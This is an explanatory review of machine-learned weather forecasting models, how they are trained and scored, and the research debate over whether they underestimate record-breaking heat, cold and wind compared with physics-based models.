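# Where data-driven weather models fail: changed regimes, unprecedented extremes and the judgement of forecasters

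## How learned weather models work and what lies outside their record

A data-driven, or learned, weather model is a neural network that makes forecasts from patterns in decades of past weather, without solving the equations that govern how air moves. Since 2022 such models have matched the best conventional forecasts on most average measures of accuracy, and often beaten them, using a small fraction of the computing power. Several weather services now run them every day. Researchers still disagree about how far to rely on them when the weather is more extreme than anything on record, or when the atmosphere, or the way people observe it, changes.

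### Two ways of computing a forecast

Physics-based models, the older kind, use the equations of atmospheric motion to forecast the weather, a method also called numerical weather prediction. A model divides the atmosphere into grid boxes, computes from the present wind, pressure, temperature and moisture how each will change over a short interval, and repeats the calculation from the new values. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this in 1922 with a slide rule and a table of logarithms, and needed six weeks to compute six hours of weather at a single point (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022, *FourCastNet*). The method became useful only with the electronic computers of the 1950s. Individual clouds are smaller than the grid boxes, so modellers represent their effects with approximate formulas, which remain a source of error. Better observations, formulas and computers have added roughly a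 day of useful forecast range per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

Both kinds of model usually begin from an analysis, the best available estimate of the atmosphere at the starting hour. Instruments measure only parts of the atmosphere. To fill the gaps, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual benchmark, combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from its own physics-based model (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

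GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather from two states of the atmosphere six hours apart (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). For a forecast starting at 06:00, these are the analyses for midnight and 06:00. Each covers the globe with 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 km apart at the equator, and holds 227 numbers per point: five quantities at the surface and six more at each of 37 heights. From these the network computes how every value will change over the next six hours, and adding the changes to the 06:00 state gives the forecast for noon. The network then uses the 06:00 and noon states to compute 18:00. Repeating this for forty steps in all produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip. ECMWF's physics-based forecast took about an hour.

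Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the step that most such models share as

x̂(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, the hat marks a prediction, Δt is the length of the step and f is the neural network.

Training sets the 36.7 million adjustable numbers in GraphCast's version of f, and nobody writes an equation of motion into it. The network predicts the next state for some moment in the archive, and the training program measures the squared difference from the state that followed and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over 39 years of weather, from 1979 to 2017. Lam and colleagues began with single six-hour steps and gradually lengthened the runs to twelve steps, so that training also covered the errors that build up when the network works from its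 own output. Minimising squared error pushes such a model towards the conditional mean, which is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the present state.

The dispute over records comes from this difference in construction. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the equations of motion don't change at a historical record and hold at 45 °C as they do at 25 °C. A neural network fits f to examples, and nothing guarantees how the fit behaves beyond them. But Messori and colleagues note that the approximate formulas inside physics-based models may also work worse in extremes than in ordinary weather.

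### The archive, the benchmarks and the main models

Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which is a consistent reconstruction of past global weather. It gives the hourly state of the atmosphere on a quarter-degree grid, and modellers usually train on the years from 1979 onwards. Its successor, ERA6, is in production, and the first data will probably be available at the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining old observations with one fixed version of its physics-based model, the version it used for daily forecasts in 2016, so later upgrades to the forecasts don't cause jumps in the archive. Beucler and colleagues stress that learned models depend on physics-based modelling for their training data, starting states and benchmarks, all of which would deteriorate if that modelling did.

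Researchers usually compare learned models with two forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). HRES is a single high-resolution forecast. The IFS ensemble, which many papers call ENS, is a set of about 50 slightly different forecasts. Small initial errors grow quickly in the atmosphere, and the spread among these forecasts indicates how uncertain the outcome is. To score HRES, researchers use the analyses from which it started, collected in a dataset named HRES-fc0, as a stand-in for the truth.

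HRES no longer exists as a separate product. ECMWF had already made it the same as the ensemble's control forecast, the member that starts from the unaltered analysis (ECMWF, 2025), and dropped the duplicate in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Published comparisons with HRES still make sense, but the forecast they refer to is now called the control.

Learned models also come in single and ensemble forms. GraphCast is deterministic, meaning it gives one value for each place and time. FuXi, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather are also deterministic. Much of the evidence on extremes concerns these three models.

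A probabilistic model gives a range of outcomes with probabilities. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents GenCast, which does this by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. GenCast starts from random noise and removes it in repeated passes until it reaches a plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours after the previous one. Thirty of these twelve-hour steps make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with fresh noise produces another member of the ensemble.

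WeatherNext 2, also from Google, is faster because it needs only one pass per step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, a functional generative network (FGN), which feeds 32 random numbers into the network's layers. The same 32 numbers apply across the whole globe, which encourages each ensemble member to vary coherently instead of having unrelated errors in different places. WeatherNext 2 also pools forecasts from four separately trained networks to cover uncertainty about the model itself. ECMWF's learned system, the AIFS, has a deterministic version (AIFS Single) and an ensemble version (AIFS ENS).

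### Scores and headline results

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the usual score for single forecasts. It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 °C give an RMSE of 2.45 °C, compared with a plain average of 2 °C.

For yes-or-no events, such as whether the temperature will pass 41 °C, researchers use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

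The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of an ensemble. For N members x₁ to x_N and an observed value y,

CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance of the members from the outcome, and the second, which is subtracted, measures the spread among them. Suppose three members forecast 38, 40 and 42 °C and the observation is 43 °C. The distances are 5, 3 and 1, so the first term is 3. The differences between members, with each pair counted in both directions, add up to 16, and 16 divided by 18 is 0.89. The CRPS is therefore 3 − 0.89 = 2.11 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). A single forecast of 40 °C would have scored 3 K, its absolute error. One of the three members exceeds the 41 °C threshold, and so does the observation, so the Brier score is (1/3 − 1)², or 0.44.

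Alet and colleagues give this formula and note that it is a biased estimate of the CRPS for the distribution from which the members are drawn. A "fair" version divides the second sum by 2N(N − 1), which lowers the score here from 2.11 K to 1.67 K. Both versions are in use, so CRPS values from different papers are not always comparable. Lower is better for all three scores. The Brier score and the CRPS are proper scores: a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probabilities and cannot improve it by exaggerating the chance of a record.

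Two comparisons established the reputation of learned models. Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast against HRES for 2018 on 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for). GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90% of them, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. Smoother forecasts tend to have a lower RMSE, and GraphCast's are smoother than those of HRES, so the team also compared the two after blurring each model's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its RMSE. GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88% of targets. Price and colleagues then compared GenCast with the IFS ensemble for 2019 and found that GenCast had the better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

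These percentages are less decisive than they look. Neighbouring heights and variables rise and fall together, so the 1,320 targets are not independent tests, as Price and colleagues acknowledge. Both teams also used different references for the two kinds of model, scoring the learned one against ERA5 and the physics-based one against HRES-fc0. Alet and colleagues have since eased this concern by scoring a retrained GenCast and the IFS ensemble against HRES-fc0 alone for 2023, and the result held. Both results are also averages over the globe and a whole year of mostly unremarkable days, which is a more serious limit on what they show about extremes.

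### What runs in late 2026

Learned models have since moved from research into daily service. AIFS Single became fully operational on 25 February 2025 (Chantry, 2025, *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*), and AIFS ENS followed on 1 July (ECMWF slides, 2025). Second versions replaced both on 12 May 2026 and run beside the IFS.

In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a learned single forecast (AIGFS), a learned ensemble (AIGEFS) and a hybrid that combines the learned and physics-based ensembles. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, and that the agency does not intend to replace the older models. The German and Canadian weather services have their own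 learned systems, AICON and GEML.

Google replaced WeatherNext 2 in its consumer products in September 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a successor that takes in live satellite images and trains partly on weather-station readings. The accuracy figures are the company's own. ECMWF now runs an experimental real-time system, AI-DOP, that forecasts directly from observations without an analysis. In May 2026, ECMWF stopped running daily forecasts from outside models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Studies of those two models describe an early generation of learned weather models.

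### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

People call weather unprecedented when it breaks a local record, when the state of the atmosphere resembles nothing in a model's training data, or when familiar conditions start producing different weather. One event can fit all three descriptions, but each can occur without the others.

A record-breaking event is a value beyond the highest or lowest in a stated reference period, at that place and time of year. Van Velthoven and colleagues take each grid cell on land (outside Antarctica) and each calendar month, find the highest ERA5 value between 1979 and 2021, and count anything above it in 2022 as a heat record. They measure its depth as

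d = (x − r)/s

where x is the new value, r the old record and s the standard deviation of that month's highest values from year to year. If the old record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 °C, a value of 43 °C has a depth of 2. Their cells are 1.5 degrees wide and they read ERA5 twice a day, so these are records in a reconstruction and need not match those of any thermometer.

Records in this sense are common. In a stable climate, each of 44 years would be equally likely to hold the highest January value, so the latest year would have a 1 in 44 chance of setting the record. Each month has both a heat record and a cold record, which gives a single place 24 such chances a year, enough to set a new record about every two years. Warming has made heat records more frequent. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work by Fischer and colleagues which found that heat records over land now fall several times more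 often than they would in a stable climate.

A temperature that breaks a local record may still be well within the range of a global model's training data. A record for May may be an ordinary July temperature in the same town. A temperature of 43 °C would break the record in Paris but is normal on a summer afternoon in Baghdad, and ERA5 covers both cities. Researchers disagree about whether a model can apply what it learned from Iraq to France, an ability they call translocation.

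A record's reference period can also differ from the years a model trained on. In the comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 had trained on data through 2021 and a small version of GenCast only through 2018. If a heatwave in 2020 set the local record, only WeatherNext 2 had trained on it, so a new record in 2022 was further beyond the small GenCast's training data.

A state can also be unfamiliar without breaking any record. Easterly gales and temperatures of 25 °C may each be ordinary at some place but never have occurred there together. Each state contains 235 million numbers, so no day repeats another exactly. A state is familiar if the training years hold something similar in the respects that shape the following days, which is much harder to measure than whether it breaks a record. Messori and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and Dai of FuXi-S2S, a version of FuXi for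 longer ranges. The model forecast cold spells over Eurasia three to four weeks ahead with some skill, but did less well when the circulation was of an unusual type with few counterparts in the training data. The extreme cases are gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent, or nearly absent, from the record, such as a tropical cyclone stronger than any in ERA5.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. The inputs shift when the atmosphere is in a state unlike those in the training data. The relation between the inputs and the weather that follows can also shift, and then a model can be wrong even on a day that looks normal.

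Something close to this happened when ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026. The new version represents sea ice and the snow on it differently, so it produces a different analysis from the same observations. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a test, run before the switch, that started several learned models from the new analysis for two months of late winter. The IFS's own forecasts improved with the upgrade. GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the first AIFS became less accurate, and GraphCast forecast lower temperatures than before over north-eastern Europe and Russia. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed. The models that lost accuracy were those given a final round of training on recent analyses, which normally improves forecasts but ties a model more closely to one version of the analysis.

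Retraining only partly solved the problem. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, added five months of trial data from the new IFS to the training of the second AIFS. Its errors in near-surface temperature over the Arctic, measured against the new analysis, were still up to 30% larger than its predecessor's errors measured against the old analysis. The losses were less evident against observations. The comparison mixes two effects, because the new analyses were both the standard for measuring errors and somewhat unfamiliar inputs. Still, the larger errors came from a change in how ECMWF estimates the state of the Arctic air, without any record extreme or change in the air itself.

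The weather can cause the same kind of shift by itself. Meteorologists call a persistent pattern of large-scale circulation or climate a regime, and a move to another pattern a regime change. The new regime may consist of states with few precedents. It may also change how familiar states develop, because of something the model's inputs leave out. GraphCast's weather variables, for instance, do not include sea-surface temperature, so two days with the same air but different sea temperatures can give the network nearly the same inputs and still develop differently.

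## The view that learned models cannot forecast beyond their records

Some statisticians and climate scientists think that learned models cannot forecast weather much more extreme than any in their training data. Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology calls this limit an "implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence by comparing learned models with ECMWF's HRES on about 249,000 local records from a single year.

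The argument for this view is about extrapolation, or prediction outside the range of the data. The equations of motion in a physics-based model still hold when the weather breaks a record, but a network's fit to its archive may not. A learned model should therefore do worse than a physics-based one in record-breaking weather, and its errors should grow with the margin by which the record is broken.

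### How well the premises hold

The idea that neural networks can predict only within the range of their training data comes from statistics. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that the mathematical guarantees for such methods usually assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Neural networks have almost no built-in assumptions, so they can fit complicated data. But their behaviour is arbitrary where there are no data, and any guarantee there requires an extra assumption.

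Small experiments support this view. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations that drastically simplify convection, and its solution traces a two-lobed figure without ever repeating itself. Messori and colleagues recall a 2019 test by Scher and Messori in which a network reproduced the figure almost perfectly after training on all of it, but did very badly in any part left out of the training. (Sun and colleagues later ran a similar test on FourCastNet, leaving strong tropical cyclones out of its training.) *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity* (2026) describes a network trained on only one lobe, which estimated the growth of small disturbances much more accurately there than elsewhere.

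Weather networks learn more than a catalogue of past days. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather under conditions very unlike its training data. In one, they added a steady source of heat in the tropics to a time-averaged atmosphere. The model produced the response that theory predicts near the heating, with waves spreading towards higher latitudes. The experiments tested how disturbances travel and develop, but did not test whether the model reaches record values.

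Whether a record lies "outside the data" depends on the definition. Under one common definition, extrapolation means predicting any case outside the convex hull of the training cases, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that with more than about a hundred variables a new case almost never falls inside the hull. By that standard almost every weather forecast is an extrapolation, including the everyday ones that learned models get right. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, under which at least one variable must go above its highest training value or below its lowest. Even when next week's heatwave sets a record by this test, the forecast may start from a state with no record values in it, and the network then has to move beyond familiar conditions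 step by step.

Theory and experiments partly establish how a network continues beyond its data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that the predictions of a simple network with the most common type of unit soon follow a straight line outside its training data. These predictions are right if the true relation is linear and the training data cover every direction, but wrong if the relation steepens, as it does for the amount of water vapour that air can hold as it warms. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, the predictions of larger networks often drifted towards a constant, the best guess that could be made without using the input. GraphCast predicts changes, so its constant would be the average six-hour change, which is close to zero.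 Drifting towards it would make GraphCast forecast too little change, which would look very much like a ceiling. But Kang and colleagues worked with images and text, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in a weather model.

Physics-based models have their own weak points in extremes, so only a comparison of actual forecasts can show how much the equations help.

### The test on records

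Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data for 1979–2017 to find the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed for each calendar month in every quarter-degree land cell. They left out Antarctica, where some learned models behave oddly. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond the 1979–2017 extreme counted as a record. They did not update these extremes during the test, because the models don't learn from new weather once training ends. They chose the two test years because the public archive of forecasts held GraphCast for both and FuXi only for 2020.

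In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With 244,450 cells and two readings a day, about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record, so heat records hardly affect an average over the whole year.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times. Pangu-Weather did not, but all three beat HRES on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short range and smaller beyond five days. This timing supports the view that learned models cannot forecast beyond their records. Critics object that the learned models forecast an average of possible outcomes, which flattens extremes, while HRES forecasts a single outcome. But possible outcomes have had little time to diverge after a day or two, so averaging should do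 least harm at the short lead times where the learned models were furthest behind.

In the learned models' two-day forecasts, errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record exceeded the old extreme. The squared RMSE is the squared bias (the average error) plus the variance of the errors, and here most of it came from bias. The models forecast too little heat for heat records, too little cold for cold records and too little wind for wind records. A model that could never forecast above 40 °C would miss a 41 °C day by 1 °C and a 44 °C day by 4 °C. The results resemble a looser version of such a limit, which Zhang and colleagues call a soft cap.

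HRES was steadier. Its error for cold records stayed nearly constant whatever the margin, though it did underestimate heat and wind records a little.

The cap that Zhang and colleagues describe is local. GraphCast's training data included temperatures of 44 °C elsewhere in the world, but the study found that the models tend to fall short of such values in places that had not reached them before.

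The learned models also forecast too few records. HRES forecast about as many records as its own analyses contained, but slightly too many heat records at short range. The team used precision and recall to check whether the forecasts picked the right places and times. Precision is the share of forecast records that happened, and recall is the share of actual records that were forecast. If 100 cells set a record and a model forecasts 50, of which 40 are correct, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

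Low recall could simply mean that a model runs a little cool, which a forecaster could fix by raising all its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by shifting the forecasts:

scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts

They varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 and plotted precision against recall. For every type of record and every lead time, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall, so a simple upward correction would not have closed the gap. GraphCast's developers had found that it outperformed HRES on more moderate extremes. The three learned models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they share a training archive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

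### The authors' checks and what they leave open

Selecting cases because they turned out extreme is risky, since a model that forecast records far too often would look good on them. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES again had lower errors, though on far fewer events.

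They also changed the reference data. In the main test, they scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. For the heat and cold records in ERA5, HRES-fc0 is slightly less extreme, which gave HRES a slightly easier target. So the team took the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from ECMWF's analyses, and used HRES-fc0 to identify the records and score every model. HRES still performed better on the resulting 170,136 heat, 109,155 cold and 338,235 wind records for 2020.

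Lack of precedent can't be the whole reason for the operational GraphCast's errors in this check. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model had a final round of training on HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021. The test year falls inside that period, so the model had apparently trained on the records it later underestimated. The GraphCast in the main 2020 test had likewise trained through 2019, two years beyond the period that defined the records.

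The ranking is robust. It held in 2018, when the tropical Pacific was in a different phase of the El Niño cycle, and across seasons and climate zones. It also held when the team replaced calendar months with a moving 31-day window, which cut the 2020 count to 90,471 heat and 18,054 cold records. The learned models even had an advantage in the set-up, because their ERA5 starting states used observations from up to nine hours after the starting time, compared with three hours for HRES.

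The study counts each grid cell separately, so a single event such as the Siberian heatwave of 2020 supplies a great many records. The sample therefore holds less evidence than its size suggests, and the narrow confidence bands probably overstate the certainty. The study omits rainfall, because the team considered ERA5's rainfall too unreliable, and it also omits readings from weather stations.

All the learned models in the test were deterministic. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble because they train on the same archive, but they tested none. Sebastian Engelke, one of the authors, was more optimistic, telling Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that probabilistic models are more likely to capture records. Van Velthoven and colleagues have since found learned ensembles ahead of the IFS ensemble on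 record heat, as have Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds even deterministic learned models ahead in most cases, once every forecast has had the same statistical recalibration.

Researchers who hold this view give moderate practical advice. Erich Fischer, a co-author, described the result to Tandon as a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), the team recommends running physics-based and learned models in parallel.

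### Two heatwaves and a winter storm

Zhang, Engelke and Jakob Zscheischler had already studied three individual events with other colleagues in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024), which compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. The two papers are therefore not fully independent evidence.

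In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest killed more than 1,400 people and reached 49.6 °C, breaking Canada's all-time record by 4.6 °C. Across the whole region, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models up to six and a half days ahead, although the learned models had been more accurate than HRES in the ordinary summer of 2022. Beyond a week, every model did badly. The learned models' errors rose to at least three times their 2022 level, and HRES's to about twice. This roughly fits the ceiling argument, though the evidence comes from three days of one heatwave. In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES, and they were better at forecasting the drop in temperature afterwards.

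The result was different for the North American winter storm of February 2021, which froze pipes and led to power cuts across Texas. Pasche and colleagues looked at wind chill, an index that combines temperature and wind, and found that all the models struggled to forecast its lowest values. But GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES at several lead times. The errors in HRES varied with the forecast's starting time, while those of the two learned models fell on the same calendar days however late the forecast began. Pasche and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network that can't predict an extreme value will miss it even when the forecast starts late, but may pick up subtle early signs of the event that HRES handles badly.

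Messori and colleagues classify the storm as an extreme with precedents in the training data, so the good forecasts don't contradict the argument that learned models cannot forecast beyond their records. They also cite Huang and colleagues' study of the same freeze, in which Microsoft's Aurora matched the American physics-based model one day ahead but was less accurate by day seven.

The third event, a humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023, is harder to interpret. The learned models underestimated the heat danger over Bangladesh by more than HRES did. However, none of them forecasts humidity at ground level, so the team had to substitute humidity at a pressure of 1,000 hPa, close to the surface. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 also differed considerably in surface humidity.

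Pasche and colleagues call evidence of this kind anecdotal and raise a problem with choosing events by the damage they did. A storm may do more harm because the operational forecast missed it, and a collection of such storms would make HRES look worse than it is.

### The peer-reviewed literature

The review by Messori and colleagues is much broader. They searched the Web of Science database on 30 October 2026, found 646 distinct papers and kept 73 that compare learned or hybrid forecasts of extreme weather with physics-based ones. For extremes with precedents in the training data, the results divide roughly as follows.

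| Type of weather | Learned models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and cold extremes | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium range | High latitudes, many land areas at longer range |
| Strong wind | Errors at individual grid points, in some regions | Peak winds in storms, strength of jets |
| Heavy rain | High-resolution forecasts, location of the heaviest rain | Single forecasts of the most extreme amounts |
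| Atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) | Location, errors in moisture transport | Detection, size and strength |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |
| Several weeks ahead | Longer lead times | Shorter lead times, cold waves, unusual events |

Messori and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to method. In studies of atmospheric rivers, for example, learned models have lower errors in moisture transport when researchers compare forecast and outcome point by point. But when researchers examine each river as a single object, the rivers in the learned forecasts are too small, too weak and too smooth. The choice of reference data also matters, since a learned model that does well against ERA5 may show no advantage against weather station observations.

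Messori and colleagues review 73 papers, only a handful of which deal explicitly with records. They conclude that physics-based models still have the advantage on records, relying mainly on Zhang and colleagues, whose test they call the most comprehensive available. Their conclusion is therefore not much stronger than that one study.

Results from individual events are mixed. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in twelve hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models forecast the time and place of the front better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but they did not reproduce its extreme temperature contrast. In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. In forecasts started a few days before, GraphCast predicted the location and development of the rain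 better than HRES, but HRES predicted the total amount better. In both cases the learned models forecast the event but underestimated its size. The GenEPS ensemble did better in northern China's heatwave of June 2023, where its probabilities were more skilful than those of the IFS ensemble, although the averages of both ensembles were too low in the north-east.

As Messori and colleagues stress, nearly all the published tests on records use deterministic models trained to minimise squared error. Their review's formal search excluded preprints, so its conclusion does not take into account the studies of learned ensembles by Van Velthoven, Wessel and their colleagues. The review mentions conflicting results in the unpublished literature but leaves them to be resolved by peer review.

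## The view that the fault lies in the type of forecast and the scoring

Critics of Zhang and colleagues agree that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi underestimated records, but dispute that this shows a limit on what learned models can forecast. They argue that a deterministic learned model forecasts an average of possible outcomes, which is always milder than the most extreme of them. They also argue that testing only on days that turned out extreme favours forecasts that exaggerate. If they are right, learned models that forecast probabilities should do as well on records as physics-based ensembles once the scoring includes ordinary days. Wessel and colleagues tested this on the weather of 2022, as did Van Velthoven and colleagues.

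### Why squared error leads to an average

Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 30 °C or 40 °C, with equal probability. A forecast of 40 °C has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, which averages 50. A forecast of 35 °C has a squared error of 25 every time. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards 35 °C, even though that temperature will not occur.

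The general proof is short. Let Y be the outcome, c the forecast and μ the conditional mean. Writing Y − c as (Y − μ) + (μ − c), squaring it and averaging over the possible outcomes gives

E[(Y − c)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − c)²

The cross term disappears because Y − μ averages to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the outcomes, which no forecast can change. The second is smallest when c equals μ. HRES is a single run of the equations of motion, so it gives one possible outcome rather than an average.

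If a storm could hit any of several towns, the mean forecast shows a weak storm over all of them. Squared-error scoring favours this smoothing partly because of what meteorologists call the double penalty. If a 20 m/s wind strikes one of two neighbouring grid cells and the other stays calm, a forecast that puts the wind in the wrong cell is off by 20 m/s twice, for a total squared error of 800. A forecast of calm in both cells has an error of 400, and a forecast of 10 m/s in both has an error of only 200. The blurred forecast has the lowest error, although the misplaced storm might have been the more useful warning.

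### Why even a perfect average falls short on records

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that a perfect mean forecast underestimates any set of outcomes chosen for being extreme. Across all days on which the conditional mean is 36 °C, the errors of a 36 °C forecast cancel out. But the days that passed 40 °C have an average above 36 °C, so the same forecast is too low for them on average. Raising the threshold to 42 °C removes the mildest of those days, and the shortfall grows.

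An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the temperature anomaly, the departure from normal for the time of year, is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one predictable with variance 9 K² and one unpredictable with variance 2.25 K². The perfect mean forecast equals the predictable part. Among days with the same observed anomaly, the forecast averages 9/(9 + 2.25), or 0.8, of that anomaly, so on average it underestimates a 10 K anomaly by 2 K and a 15 K anomaly by 3 K.

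The error grows linearly, much as Zhang and colleagues found, even though this forecast has no ceiling. Under a hard ceiling, the error would grow by 1 K for each extra kelvin of heat, compared with 0.2 K here. A soft ceiling could produce any slope in between, so linear growth alone can't show whether a model has a ceiling. The mean forecast also predicts too few extremes. In the example, about 14 in 10,000 days exceed 10 K, but only about 4 in 10,000 forecasts do.

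Averaging can explain why learned models forecast too few records and underestimate the bigger ones by more, but not why HRES had smaller errors on those same records. A single run of a perfect physics-based model would combine the same predictable part with its own random version of the unpredictable part, so it would forecast extremes as often as they happen. But on days with an observed anomaly of 10 K, its forecasts would also average 8 K, and its errors would be more scattered than those of the mean forecast. To have smaller errors on the records, HRES must have contained more information about those days, been biased towards extremes, or benefited from the data used as the truth.

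### The forecaster's dilemma and a score that avoids it

Scoring only extreme days rewards forecasts that lean towards extremes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. If the perfect mean forecast in the example is multiplied by 1.25, it averages exactly 10 K on days with an observed anomaly of 10 K. But when it predicts 10 K, the observed anomaly averages only 8 K. Its mean squared error over all days also rises, from 2.25 to 2.81 K².

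The choice of score can determine which forecast ranks first. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 outcomes and built several forecasts from identical information. The conditional mean had the lowest RMSE, the median had the lowest absolute error, and a deliberately high forecast, set at the value the outcome exceeds only 10% of the time, did best on the score designed for that target. When the team squared the outcomes to make the extremes larger, the high forecast did best on all three scores because its values were larger.

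The usual remedy is to score every day but look only at the part of the forecast beyond a fixed threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this. For a threshold t it is

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, it is enough to raise every value below the threshold up to the threshold and then compute the ordinary CRPS. Take the earlier ensemble of 38, 40 and 42 °C with a record of 41 °C. The members become 41, 41 and 42. If the day reaches 43 °C, the score is 1.44 K, mostly for forecasting too little heat. If it reaches only 39 °C, the score is 0.11 K, a small penalty for the one member that forecast a record. Because both misses and false alarms count, exaggeration no longer pays.

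### Learned ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, with the IFS ensemble. They examined forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made twelve hours to five days ahead. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and the study used HRES-fc0 as the truth. It counted a value as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum for 1979–2017 in the same grid cell, month and hour.

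For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was above every IFS member even in the forecast made twelve hours before, whereas WeatherGen kept a substantial probability near the observed value. The learned models were not always closer, and their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

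Weather services rarely publish raw ensembles, so the team also corrected the IFS ensemble statistically. For each grid cell, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's mean and spread, and replaced its members with draws from a normal distribution. Only 9–16% of records then exceeded every member, and the average forecast on record days was about as accurate as those of the learned models. Much of the raw ensemble's trouble with records therefore comes from a correctable bias and a spread that is too narrow. But the correction improved the Brier score for records by only 14%, and the corrected ensemble caught more records partly by forecasting too many, about 1.4 times as many as occurred.

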